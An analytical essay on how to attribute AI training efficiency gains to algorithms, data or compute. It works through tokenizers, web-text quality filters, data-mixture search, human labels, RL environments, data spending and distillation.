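Byte-pair encoding is the most common way to build a tokenizer. It starts with single bytes and finds the pair that most often appears side by side in a sample of text. It joins that pair into a new token, then repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. In English text it might join "t" and "h" early on, and later "th" and "e". The procedure takes a few lines of code, but the vocabulary it produces depends on the sample. A vocabulary fitted to English splits Finnish into many short fragments, so a model has to process more tokens to read a Finnish sentence than it would with a vocabulary fitted to Finnish.

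The speedrun's organizers had to rule on this case. In January 2025, when the record was 2.99 minutes, an entrant using a different tokenizer finished in 2.77. The organizers listed the run as notable but "technically outside the rules", because the training and validation tokens had changed. They also explained that the run was no more data-efficient than others. The new tokenizer covered as many bytes per token with a vocabulary nearly half the size, which shrank the layers that read tokens in and score the possible next ones. This reduced parameters and FLOP, much as a better architecture would, and the underlying web pages stayed the same. The gain therefore passes the fixed-corpus test if "corpus" means text, but fails if it means tokens, as it does in the speedrun.

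The stricter reading has a practical basis. Loss is an average per token, so it changes with the tokenizer even if the predictions are equally good. If one tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens, a model with a loss of 3.28 per token has a total loss of 820 on the passage. If a second tokenizer splits the same passage into 200 tokens, a model that gives the passage the same probability has a loss of 820 / 200, or 4.1 per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes this difference. Both models then score about 1.18 bits per byte, after converting from natural logarithms to bits.

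Parameter Golf, a training contest run by OpenAI, uses this measure. Entrants may change the tokenizer or even the data set, according to the guide *Record submissions*, as long as they show that they calculated bits per byte correctly. An entry that the speedrun's organizers would exclude could therefore hold the record in Parameter Golf.

A tokenizer counts as an algorithm under the copying test, because its vocabulary is a small file that a developer can publish without releasing the text used to build it. The vocabulary also fits Romer's definition of an idea, because it is a set of instructions for splitting text. Jones and Tonetti similarly treat a trained self-driving program as an idea and the driving records as an input used to produce it.

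The cost test mostly gives the same answer, since a developer fits the tokenizer once and then uses it in every run. New languages or new kinds of text require fitting it again. This exception matters for an estimate that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites, a gain of 1.68 from better tokenizers. The paper treats the estimate as highly uncertain and leaves it out of its main total. The figure goes back to a 2024 study by Ali and colleagues, where the inefficient choice was to train a multilingual model with a tokenizer fitted to English. Much of the improvement comes from fitting the tokenizer to a more suitable corpus, which is hard to describe as a better algorithm.

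It is unclear whether the tokenizer works alone. The finished vocabulary works with the old recipe and the old text, as the speedrun entry showed, but the procedure for making one needs a sample corpus, and a badly chosen sample can cancel the benefit of a good procedure.

### A fact or a choice

Experiments can't settle the disagreement over tokenizers. Researchers can measure how much compute a run needs with the old tokenizer and with the new one, on either corpus, and every contest organizer would have to accept the results. But whether to credit the difference to the algorithm or to the data seems to be a choice.

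Some choices are still better than others. Denison proposed matching each source of growth to whatever could change it. Under his proposal, capital's contribution is the part of growth that would change if people invested more, and knowledge's contribution is the part that would change if people knew more. He thought it confusing to credit capital with gains that existed only because someone had designed a better machine.

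Denison's rule is useful for the model of Cunningham and colleagues, where the boundary is otherwise unclear. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a better corpus raises efficiency by reducing that compute. But data is also a separate input in the model, so a careless user could count the same improvement twice. Under Denison's rule, a filter that AI systems can improve belongs in the loop through which AI speeds up its own progress, whoever owns the filtered text. Records that only people can supply, such as the results of new medical trials, belong outside that loop.

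Someone choosing an optimizer doesn't need this distinction and should hold the corpus fixed. But whether a small company can catch up depends on what it can copy, so for that question a public corpus belongs with the published algorithms.

Denison also thought that the label would make little difference to a sophisticated reader, who could move an item from one heading to the other "at will" once someone had isolated and measured it. He doubted that anyone could ever do this for the equipment that firms were running longer.

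## Filtering classifiers and data mixture optimization

Developers can improve a corpus without collecting new text by removing the worst documents or changing how much they draw from each source. Software now does much of both tasks and needs compute to do them, so the gains could plausibly be credited to algorithms, data or compute.

### Building a quality filter

The raw material is usually Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The *DataComp-LM* team extracted 240 trillion tokens of text from it and used simple rules to remove spam and duplicates. They then built a quality filter as follows:

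1. They chose about 200,000 examples of good text. Some came from a collection of instructions with answers, and others were popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple language.
2. They trained a small classifier to tell these examples from 200,000 random web documents. The classifier, fastText, is a very simple program that looks at words and pairs of neighboring words.
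3. They used the classifier to score every document.
4. They kept the top 10 percent. After this step and the earlier cleaning, 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens were left, a corpus they named DCLM-Baseline.
5. They checked the result by training language models on it with a fixed recipe and comparing their benchmark scores with those of models trained on other selections.

The choice of examples mattered more than the threshold. In tests with 7-billion-parameter models, the filter led to an average score of 41.0 on 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The score fell to 35.7 with Wikipedia articles as the examples of good text, and to 38.7 when the filter kept 20 percent of documents instead of 10. More sophisticated filters did worse than fastText, including one that used a language model to classify pages as useful or not. The team found that human judgments of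 quality did little to help pick good training text, so in practice "quality" meant whatever raised the benchmark scores.

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these scores, ran it over the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, and kept the pages that scored at least 3. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens.

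The small model was necessary because scoring all of FineWeb with the large model would have taken too much compute. At two operations per parameter for each token, the large model would have used 2 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than many complete training runs use.

A model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 46 percent for the same model trained on FineWeb. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the score rose from 33 to 37 percent. The threshold of 3 was a compromise between performance on tests like these and performance on others such as HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text.

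Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, reduced the compute needed for the final check. Testing a candidate data set by training a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens took about 1,200 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. They instead took a model already trained on about a trillion tokens and trained it on 10 billion more, 30 percent of them from the candidate, which took about 110 hours. This figure seems to leave out the starting model's training, which would take roughly 13,000 hours at the same rate. If that training is counted, the method saves compute only after about a dozen candidates.

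Ultra-FineWeb used these tests to choose training examples for a fastText classifier, which filtered FineWeb down to about a trillion English tokens. Models trained on 100 billion tokens averaged 42.3 on English benchmarks with FineWeb, 44.6 with FineWeb-Edu and 45.9 with Ultra-FineWeb. Adding the classifier's own selections to its training examples helped the first time but not after that.

### Choosing a mixture

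Training a full-sized model on every possible blend of data sources is too expensive, so developers usually train small proxy models on different blends and use the results to choose the blend for the large run.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) tested DoReMi, an influential early method for optimizing data mixtures, on the Pile, a corpus with 22 sources. They first trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on the standard mixture. They then trained a proxy model of the same size, and kept raising the weight of the sources on which its loss was furthest above the reference model's. They averaged the source weights over the proxy run and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting mixture. General web pages rose from 11 to 61 percent of the mixture, and scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5 to 0.4 percent.

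The large model reached the accuracy of the standard blend in 2.6 times fewer steps. The two small models used 8 percent as much compute as the full large run. Including that compute reduces the gain to 1 / (1/2.6 + 0.08), or about 2.2.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, used many more proxies but made them tiny. They trained 512 models, each with a million parameters, on a billion tokens of a different random blend of 17 sources from the Pile. They then fitted a regression to predict a model's loss from the proportions in its blend. Predicting the loss for a million new blends takes less than ten seconds on an ordinary processor, so they could search widely. They averaged the 100 blends with the lowest predicted loss.

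A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens of this mixture performed best in a comparison of 64 mixtures. The 512 proxy models, each with 1 million parameters and trained on 1 billion tokens, used a total of 512 × 6 × 10^6 × 10^9, or about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. That is about 2 percent of the compute used to train the one larger model.

RegMix works only if blends that are good for tiny models are also good for large ones. Liu and colleagues tested this up to a billion parameters and found a rank correlation of 0.97 between predicted and actual results. Other evidence is less encouraging:

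- Xie and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter proxy favored a different web source from the one their 280-million-parameter proxy had chosen.
- *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that larger models do best with more knowledge-heavy text and a smaller share of mathematics and code.
- *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that tiny proxies give inaccurate results for mathematics and code because they train too little to learn them.

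The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that even methods designed to predict how the best data mixture changes with scale are not guaranteed to work outside the range where developers tested them.

More recent methods take the supply of text into account. *Olmix* (Chen, Lo and colleagues, 2026) presents a mixing framework developed at the research institute Ai2 and tested at scale on the institute's open model Olmo 3. The model's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a search for the best mixture given the limited number of tokens available. The team also replaced the usual quality cutoff by sorting the documents within a source into quality levels and repeating the better ones more often. They compared the two approaches using 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, with as much repetition as a 4.5-trillion-token run would need. Repeating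 better documents more often beat a flat cutoff at every level of repetition they tried.

The compute needed for the search itself is also falling. *FastMix* (2026) adjusts the data mixture by gradient descent, the same method used to train a model's weights, and reports cutting the search from hundreds of GPU-hours to close to one.

### The compute that filtering uses

A classifier with 10^8 parameters that processes 10^13 tokens uses 2 × 10^8 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP. This adds 0.2 percent to the compute of a 10^24 FLOP training run, but it is twenty times the compute of a 10^20 FLOP run.

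However, the developer pays for scoring only once, and anyone with access to the filtered corpus can train on it. Let g be the gain when only training compute counts, C the compute of each run on the filtered corpus, F the cost of filtering and n the number of runs that share it. Then

net gain = g / (1 + F / (nC)).

Suppose the filter halves the compute needed for training, so g is 2. A single run of 10^20 FLOP then has a net gain of about 0.1, so the developer would have used far less compute without the filter. Twenty such runs break even, and with 200 the net gain reaches 1.8. A single run of 10^24 FLOP gets almost the full factor of 2. For a popular public corpus, the filtering compute per run soon becomes negligible.

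A small developer working alone would not score 10^13 tokens anyway. To train on D tokens without repetition, a developer who keeps a share k of the text has to score D/k tokens. If the classifier has P parameters and the language model has N, scoring costs this fraction of the training compute:

(2P × D/k) / (6ND) = P / (3kN).

If a developer scores text with a 10^8-parameter classifier and keeps 10 percent of it, scoring adds 33 percent to the compute used to train a 1-billion-parameter model but only 0.5 percent for a 70-billion-parameter model. Halving the share of text kept doubles these percentages.

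In practice, the compute needed for scoring varies widely with the classifier. Penedo and colleagues used 6,000 H100 hours to score FineWeb, more than the 3,700 that *DataComp-LM* gives for training a 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens. But Wang and colleagues report that fastText can process the same amount of text in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs and no GPU, so scoring can take very little compute.

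Choosing a filter takes more compute than scoring documents with it. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 test models while developing FineWeb, which took about 80,000 H100 hours, 13 times as many as the scoring. At the rate implied by the *DataComp-LM* figures, that is roughly 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the compute in a 10^24 FLOP training run. The tests covered every stage of FineWeb, including text extraction and the removal of duplicates, so only part of this compute went to testing filters.

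Research on training recipes also uses compute for test models, and efficiency studies usually leave it out, as Hernandez and Brown did with architecture search. An account that includes this compute for filters should also include it for optimizers and architectures. Scoring is different because the compute it takes grows with the amount of text, and it has no obvious counterpart for an optimizer.

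### Strict filters and repeated text

A stricter filter leaves less text. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), lowering the FineWeb-Edu threshold from 3 to 2 increases the corpus from 1.3 trillion tokens to 5.4 trillion. A small training run uses only part of either version, but a large one may have to repeat the stricter version several times, and the model learns less from each repetition. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens, which would require more than five passes through DCLM-Baseline.

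*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) measured the trade-off between data quality and quantity for models that match images with captions. A popular filter kept about 10 percent of a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. When models trained on 128 million samples, counting repeats, the filtered set beat the unfiltered one by an average of 7.5 percentage points across 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million samples, the unfiltered set was better. By then, the model had seen each pair in the filtered set more than 30 times.

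The paper explains the reversal with a scaling law in which the error y after n samples is

y = a × n^b + d.

Here d is the error that no amount of data removes. The exponent b is negative, and the further it is below zero, the more useful the data. The researchers assume that b shrinks toward zero with repetition. When the model sees a sample for the (k+1)th time, its exponent is

b × (1/2)^(k/τ),

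so after τ repetitions the exponent has half its original strength. A strict filter starts with a better exponent, but forces more repetition and so loses that advantage sooner. The best cutoff therefore depends on the length of the run, and the paper's subtitle states that data curation "cannot be compute agnostic".

Developers seem able to repeat text a fair amount if they adjust how they train. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared DCLM-Baseline with RefinedWeb, which is ten times larger. The fastText classifier selects DCLM-Baseline from RefinedWeb. Ten passes through DCLM-Baseline produced a better model than one pass through RefinedWeb, but only after the researchers increased weight decay, which pulls a model's weights toward zero and so discourages memorization.

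Fang and colleagues also measured how much raising the weight decay helps when text is repeated. They trained 12.6-billion-parameter models on a fixed total of 252 billion tokens. One pass over fresh text gave a score of 0.550. Ten passes over a tenth as much text gave 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with twice as much, so doubling it recovered over half of the drop. They still expect the strictly filtered corpus to do worse than the larger one when text is much scarcer than compute.

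Repetition may not be the only reason for large runs to filter less. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and tests four cutoffs. No run repeated any text, yet the best share to keep rose from 3 percent of tokens at 10^20 FLOP to 30 percent at 10^23. The fitted rule is

share kept (in percent) = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25,

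so ten times as much compute raises the best share by a factor of about 1.8. One possible explanation is that larger models can learn from noisy text that only gets in the way of smaller ones.

The evidence for this trend is thin. The curves are fitted to models trained with at most 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 FLOP is an extrapolation. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) ran a similar experiment with a different kind of filter and found no clear trend after allowing for noise.

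In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether filtering helps when compute is unlimited. They made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl, then trained models of different sizes for many passes on the original sample and on each filtered version. The smallest model did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on most of the filtered ones, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered sample. Large models even benefited from extra documents with their words shuffled into random order.

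They then compared unfiltered text with text passed through RefinedWeb's filters, using samples of up to 10 billion tokens. By extrapolation, they estimate that at about 10^30 FLOP, training on all 240 trillion tokens unfiltered would become better than filtering them. This is about 2,000 times the compute they give for the largest current pre-training runs, so filters should remain useful for years. The estimate is very uncertain because it extends the results to a pool 24,000 times larger than any they tested.

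These findings mean that the gain from a given filter depends on the scale of the training run. A study that measured a strict filter's gain at 10^20 FLOP and applied the same factor at 10^26 would probably overstate the benefit, and could report a gain where the filter made the model worse. Developers can avoid this harm by loosening the cutoff as runs grow, so filtering as a practice stays useful across scales better than any single filtered corpus does.

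The measured gain also depends on the benchmark. At a fixed cutoff of 10 percent, the benchmark-matching filter reduced the compute needed by a factor of 4.7 on average, but by a factor of 10.4 on an easy science test and 1.8 on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. When the filter targeted ten benchmarks, the resulting model ranked first on those ten but third on 39 others, so part of the measured gain came from choosing text that resembled the test.

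### Algorithm, data or compute

One argument for counting a filter as an algorithm is that it is code and adds no text. Every page in FineWeb-Edu was already in FineWeb, so the improvement comes entirely from selecting pages. The argument for counting mixture optimization as an algorithm is even simpler, because it outputs only a short list of proportions. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) treats it as a standard statistical problem of finding the best proportions of several ingredients.

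Filtering changes the corpus but not the training program. The stock of raw text is also finite, so a developer who has moved from using all of a crawl to using the best 10 percent cannot repeat that step many times before running out of text. Better classifiers can still improve the ranking, but the gain from reranking the same pages is limited.

Developers use FLOP on scoring and proxy runs to save FLOP on training. This is a good reason to subtract that compute from the gain, as the net gain formula does, but a weaker reason to classify the gain itself as compute. A good fastText filter takes as much compute to run as a bad one, so compute cannot explain the difference between them.

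The four tests mostly favor "algorithm", with exceptions that matter for large runs:

As with filters, whether a new data mixture passes when the corpus is held fixed depends on what the rules fix. It passes if they fix only the sources, but not if they fix the exact stream of tokens.

Filters are easy to copy and also work on text they weren't designed for. Wang and colleagues applied their filtering method to the *DataComp-LM* pool and raised the average English score from 45.6 to 47.3. A data mixture is harder to reuse, because DoReMi's weights for the Pile, for example, are of little use to a developer with different sources.

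**Recurring inputs.** A developer can reuse a classifier but has to score each new crawl, which takes little compute with fastText. The larger recurring need is raw text, since a filter that keeps 10 percent of tokens requires ten trillion more tokens of web pages for every trillion it adds to the corpus. Judged by what has to be supplied again each time, a strict filter looks partly like a data input.

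The *DataComp-LM* filter improved models without any change to the standard training recipe, and the paper suggests that gains from data are largely independent of training settings. The weight-decay results show that this independence weakens when data is repeated heavily. Filters and mixtures also affect each other. In *DataComp-LM*, adding books, Wikipedia and other curated sources raised the average score by 2.2 points when they were added to C4, a lightly filtered corpus, but lowered it by 1.2 points when they were added to DCLM-Baseline.

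Denison's rule, which assigns each gain to whatever could change it, can be used to split the credit. If researchers learn to rank the same pages better, the improvement comes from knowledge and belongs with algorithms. But a developer can discard 90 percent of the pages without training on the rest more than once only if it has ten times as much text as the run needs, so that part of the gain belongs with data.

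## Human-labeled data and data engineering labor

Besides filtering and mixing existing text, AI developers pay people to make new training material. Discussions of "data" often combine three kinds of paid work: labels and demonstrations from outside annotators and experts, tasks and simulated environments for reinforcement learning, and the salaried work of the engineers who build the corpus. Labels look most like a purchased input, data engineering looks like research, which growth models already include, and environments have some features of both.

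### Labels and demonstrations

In a demonstration, a person writes a good answer to a question, and the model learns to predict it token by token, as it does with web pages. Demonstrations therefore add to the corpus as any other text does, and the training recipe can stay the same.

Ratings reach the model less directly. An annotator compares two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores so that the annotator should prefer A with probability

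1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If the reward model scores answer A one point higher than answer B, it predicts a 73 percent chance that a person would prefer A. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with higher scores. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). During reinforcement learning, the language model trains on its own answers, so the human choices affect it only through the reward model.

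Some of this work now requires professional knowledge. The American company Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates to judge AI answers. According to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site The Information, Mercor pays them about two-thirds of its revenue.

Those payments are the best reason to classify labels as data. Labels pass the test of paying again, because another thousand expert ratings cost about as much as the last thousand. They also count as data under the fixed-corpus test, since new labels change the training material. They mostly count as data under the copying test too, because a competitor who reads about a private set of ratings still doesn't have the ratings, though it may be able to hire the same supplier. Mercor's customers, for example, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

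Only the test of whether data is useful on its own separates some kinds of human-labeled data from others. Demonstrations help under ordinary training, but ratings are much less useful to a developer who has no method like RLHF.

Developers pay wages for labels but not for web tokens, so analysts could weight ratings by wage, counting a doctor's more heavily than a student's, as Jorgenson and Griliches did with hours of work. These weights would be right only if developers paid in proportion to how much each rating improved the model.

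### Tasks and environments

A reinforcement learning environment consists of software in which a model can act, a task, and a grader. For example, the model might have to order a particular meal on a copy of a food delivery site, and a program would check the order. The model attempts the task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and training makes the more successful behavior more likely. If the grader can check success objectively, as a set of software tests does, researchers call the rewards verifiable.

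Barber and Denain, in Epoch AI's newsletter, describe environments as central to how leading developers now train models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, counts more than 35 companies that sell these environments. Some of the companies hire overseas developers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash, at about $20,000 per site. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies to train and develop its ChatGPT agent.

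Building professional tasks requires knowledge of the profession as well as a convincing copy of a website. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) contains 50 tax environments with 1,789 files. In one, a client who has moved out of her condo asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly found that she would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on either date, but it didn't warn her that she would no longer meet it if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. To penalize that omission, somebody had to know that a good tax adviser would mention the deadline.

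*DAYJOB* is a benchmark, but a developer could use the same kind of environment as training data.

Environments are hard to fit into the usual accounts because they contain few tokens for the model to imitate. The model mostly learns from its own attempts, so the tokens in those attempts would count as D in C ≈ 6ND. The formula does not include the number of environments or the quality of their graders.

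On the question of paying again, they initially look like algorithms. SemiAnalysis describes the website copies as a one-time purchase, and a developer can use them in many training runs. But tasks wear out as models improve. Some common methods, including the one behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare. When a model succeeds with probability p, independently each time, the chance that n attempts include both successes and failures is

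1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n.

The chance that 64 attempts at a task include both a success and a failure is about 0.6 percent if the model solves the task once in 10,000 tries, 96 percent if it solves it once in 20, and 6 percent if it solves it 999 times in 1,000. A developer whose models keep improving has to keep buying or building harder tasks, so environments are a recurring input.

The other tests don't fully agree. New environments change the training material, so they count as data under the test that holds the corpus fixed. They are also software, and Surge AI has put *DAYJOB* on a public site for other developers to download. Whether they work alone depends on the training method, and this is the hardest part of classifying them.

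### The engineers who build the corpus

Data engineers write programs that extract text and remove duplicates. They also test filters, choose data mixtures, and draft instructions for annotators. Little or nothing they write goes into the training corpus, but their work affects which documents the model is trained on, how often each is used, and what the annotators reward.

Much data engineering work resembles research on training recipes. The four tests mostly favor classifying it as "algorithm", with the same exceptions that apply to the filters and mixtures the engineers produce.

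For growth models, the more important question is whether the engineers' work is already counted elsewhere. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, research effort improves algorithmic efficiency, and human researchers are one component of that effort. The available labor figures cover all staff, so they already include the data engineers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but they warn that total headcount may not track the number of researchers.

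Suppose a data team builds a new corpus that halves the compute needed to reach some level of performance, and their colleagues halve it again with a better training recipe. Algorithmic efficiency rises fourfold. If a modeler also enters the new corpus as a doubling of data quality, they count the corpus twice and get an eightfold gain, although the developer can only match an old run that used four times as much compute.

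A modeler can avoid this in two consistent ways. The first is to leave the corpus gain in algorithmic efficiency, keep the data team in research effort, and let the data term measure only the amount of raw material. The second is to move the gain into data, reduce the efficiency gain to twofold, and take the data team out of research effort. Moving the gain but not the data team would make research look less productive than it was, which would distort estimates of the returns to research.

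Cunningham and colleagues leave some room for either treatment. Their formula for research effort has three inputs: human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. But they add data as a fourth category in their list of the research spending shares they would most like developers to disclose.

Outside annotators create less of a problem because they don't appear in a developer's headcount, so a modeler can usually count their labels as data without counting their labor twice. But this depends on who employs them. The overseas developers who copy websites are doing software engineering, and their work counts as purchased data only because another company sells it. 茄子 mentions the risk that Mercor's large customers will build their own capacity for this work. If they did, measured data purchases would fall and staff numbers would rise, even if the models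 trained on the same material.

It would be better to classify the work by how much more labor is needed to produce more data. If twice as many ratings or tasks take nearly twice as much work, they are an input, whether contractors or employees produce them. A filtering program or new grading technique that can be reused on a million more examples is closer to an algorithm, even if a vendor supplies it. Many environments would still need to be split between the two categories, because a developer can reuse a simulated website but has to write each new task.

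### Spending on data and on compute

Spending on data is some of the evidence for giving data its own term. Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that much software progress may come from better data. It noted that the data supplier Surge AI had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, and that its competitor Scale AI was probably in a similar position. It also put data-related costs, including environments, in the billions of dollars at OpenAI and Anthropic. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

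The market was still growing in the first half of 2026, when Mercor's revenue was $614 million, 70 percent more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. Mercor's June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. Adding these amounts to the developers' own data budgets would count the same spending twice.

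Compute costs far more. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) reports that OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025 and possibly as much as $19 billion in 2026. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's total costs were $34 billion in 2025 and that close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

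Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, almost four times the $2.334 billion of a year earlier, according to its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Mercor's revenue from all its foundation-model customers over the same six months was about $560 million, or a sixteenth as much. The comparison is loose because Mercor is only one supplier and Anthropic's expense probably includes running models for customers. The gap may widen, because the filing lists up to $567 billion in planned compute spending (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

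EconoTimes gives no separate figure for data from the filing. A month earlier, Cunningham and colleagues had listed how research spending is divided among people, data and compute as one of the biggest unknowns in the field. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models, so the people who build corpora may well cost more than the labels and tasks that developers buy.

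Published totals for individual models also mix these costs. Miststack's *RL Environments* relays AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimates for Meta's Llama models. They rise from under $1 million for instruction tuning of the first model in 2023 to $10–20 million for Llama 2 and over $50 million for Llama 3.1, which had a post-training team of about 200 people. He puts Tulu 3, an academic project that bought no human data, at over $1 million. Growth in these totals therefore does not measure growth in label purchases.

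### Why cost does not measure contribution

Developers have paid almost nothing for most of their pre-training text. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that, for 64 language models, paying people to write the training data would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. Data would then make up 91 to 99.9 percent of the combined cost. At the prices developers actually paid for web text, its share would be close to zero, even though the models would perform the same.

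Economists do have a reason to use spending as a weight. A firm that spends its budget well buys each input until the last dollar spent on any of them adds the same amount to output. Suppose a model's performance is

k × T^a × B^b,

where T is training compute, B is the amount of purchased data, k is a constant, and the exponents measure how much each input matters. If the prices of both inputs are fixed, the best budget has b/a dollars of data for every dollar of compute.

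If Anthropic spent $1 billion on environments in a year, that would be about 6 percent of its compute and infrastructure expense at the early 2026 rate. If b/a is 0.06, a 70 percent increase in purchased data would be equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.7^0.06, or about 1.03. Even a fourfold increase would be equivalent to only 9 percent more compute. Studies of software progress report that required compute falls by a factor of three or more each year. Growth in data purchases would explain almost none of that decline, so the spending figures would be a poor argument for a data term.

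I would be wrong to stop there, an economist might add, because the formula assumes away most of what is interesting about data.

This approach assumes that extra compute can smoothly make up for missing tasks, which may be impossible. It treats a dollar spent on data in 2026 the same as one spent in 2023, so any gain from learning which data to buy goes into the residual. It also leaves out free text and salaried work. Spending can at best indicate what a little more purchased data would add, and is a much weaker guide to what the model would lose without any purchased data.

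### Tasks and the method that needs them

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that data and compute are complements, meaning each is worth more when a developer has plenty of the other. It assumes a model makes 64 attempts at each task, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per task in one training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task five times. A developer who spends that much compute on a badly designed task wastes most of it.

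Suppose a developer spends $24 million on compute and $200 each on 10,000 tasks, for a total of $26 million. Better tasks at $2,000 each would raise the total to $44 million, or 69 percent more, so they would be worth the price if they made the whole exercise at least 69 percent more valuable. Without the compute cost, they would have to be ten times as valuable.

Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has a financial interest in the conclusion. The result also depends heavily on the token price. If a developer's own cost were $3 per million tokens, the lifetime compute cost per task would fall to $480, and the expensive tasks would have to be about 3.6 times as valuable as the cheap ones.

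The training method and the tasks are complements in a stronger sense. Mathematics problems with known answers and programs with automated tests existed long before reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards worked well for language models. Developers could use them as benchmarks or train on worked solutions, but a grader alone did little to improve a model. The method depends just as much on the tasks, because it has nothing to reinforce until something scores an attempt.

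On one reading, the algorithm deserves the credit, because the problems already existed and progress came when researchers learned how to use them. The behavior that emerged also went beyond what the tasks contained. Barber and Denain quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's observation that models trained on verifiable tasks spontaneously develop strategies resembling reasoning. SemiAnalysis gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which learned to work out where a photograph was taken although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so.

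The opposite reading is based on how the gains differed between subjects. SemiAnalysis also reports that when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into o1, its first reasoning model, the largest gains came in areas with verifiable rewards. The method was available for every subject, so it alone can't explain why mathematics and code improved more than others. A likely explanation is that they had more tasks with reliable graders. Once several developers know the method, differences in their tasks may also explain much of the difference between their models.

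The first reading explains why old problems suddenly became valuable, and the second explains where the method helped most and what a developer who already has it should buy next. Denison's rule would therefore favor crediting the algorithm with the initial breakthrough and tasks with much of the later improvement in subjects where graders are scarce. It would still credit the algorithm when a better training method produces more improvement from the same tasks.

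Part of the gain from reasoning training also depended on the compute used earlier in pre-training, which had made the models good enough to succeed occasionally. Epoch AI suggests that RLHF and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, but became very important at the scale of GPT-4. If a model almost never solves a task, reinforcement learning has almost no successes to reinforce, however good the method and the grader are.

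## Synthetic data, distillation and the compute spent on making data

Developers can also get training material from another model instead of paying people for it. Most of the cost is then the compute used to train and run that model, which efficiency studies usually leave out.

### How a model's output becomes training data

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In ordinary training, the target is the token that actually comes next in the text. In distillation, the target is the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token. The student minimizes

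−Σ p(token) × log q(token),

where p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a sentence begins "She poured herself a cup of" and continues with "tea". Ordinary training rewards only "tea". A teacher might give "tea" 50 percent, "coffee" 45 percent and "gravel" almost nothing, so the student learns more from the same sentence.

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), people also use "distillation" more loosely, for training on text that a stronger model wrote. This needs only the stronger model's answers, so it works even when that model belongs to a competitor and is available only through a paid service.

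A model can also rewrite existing text. *It's All Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model memorized the content of web pages better from rewritten versions than from word-for-word repetition. This makes rewriting attractive to developers short of good text.

Other synthetic data consists of new exercises. *It's All Training* presents SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens based mainly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model writes questions about a passage, and another writes answers with the reasoning behind them. For arithmetic, the pipeline changes the numbers in about 3,000 problem templates and recalculates the solutions.

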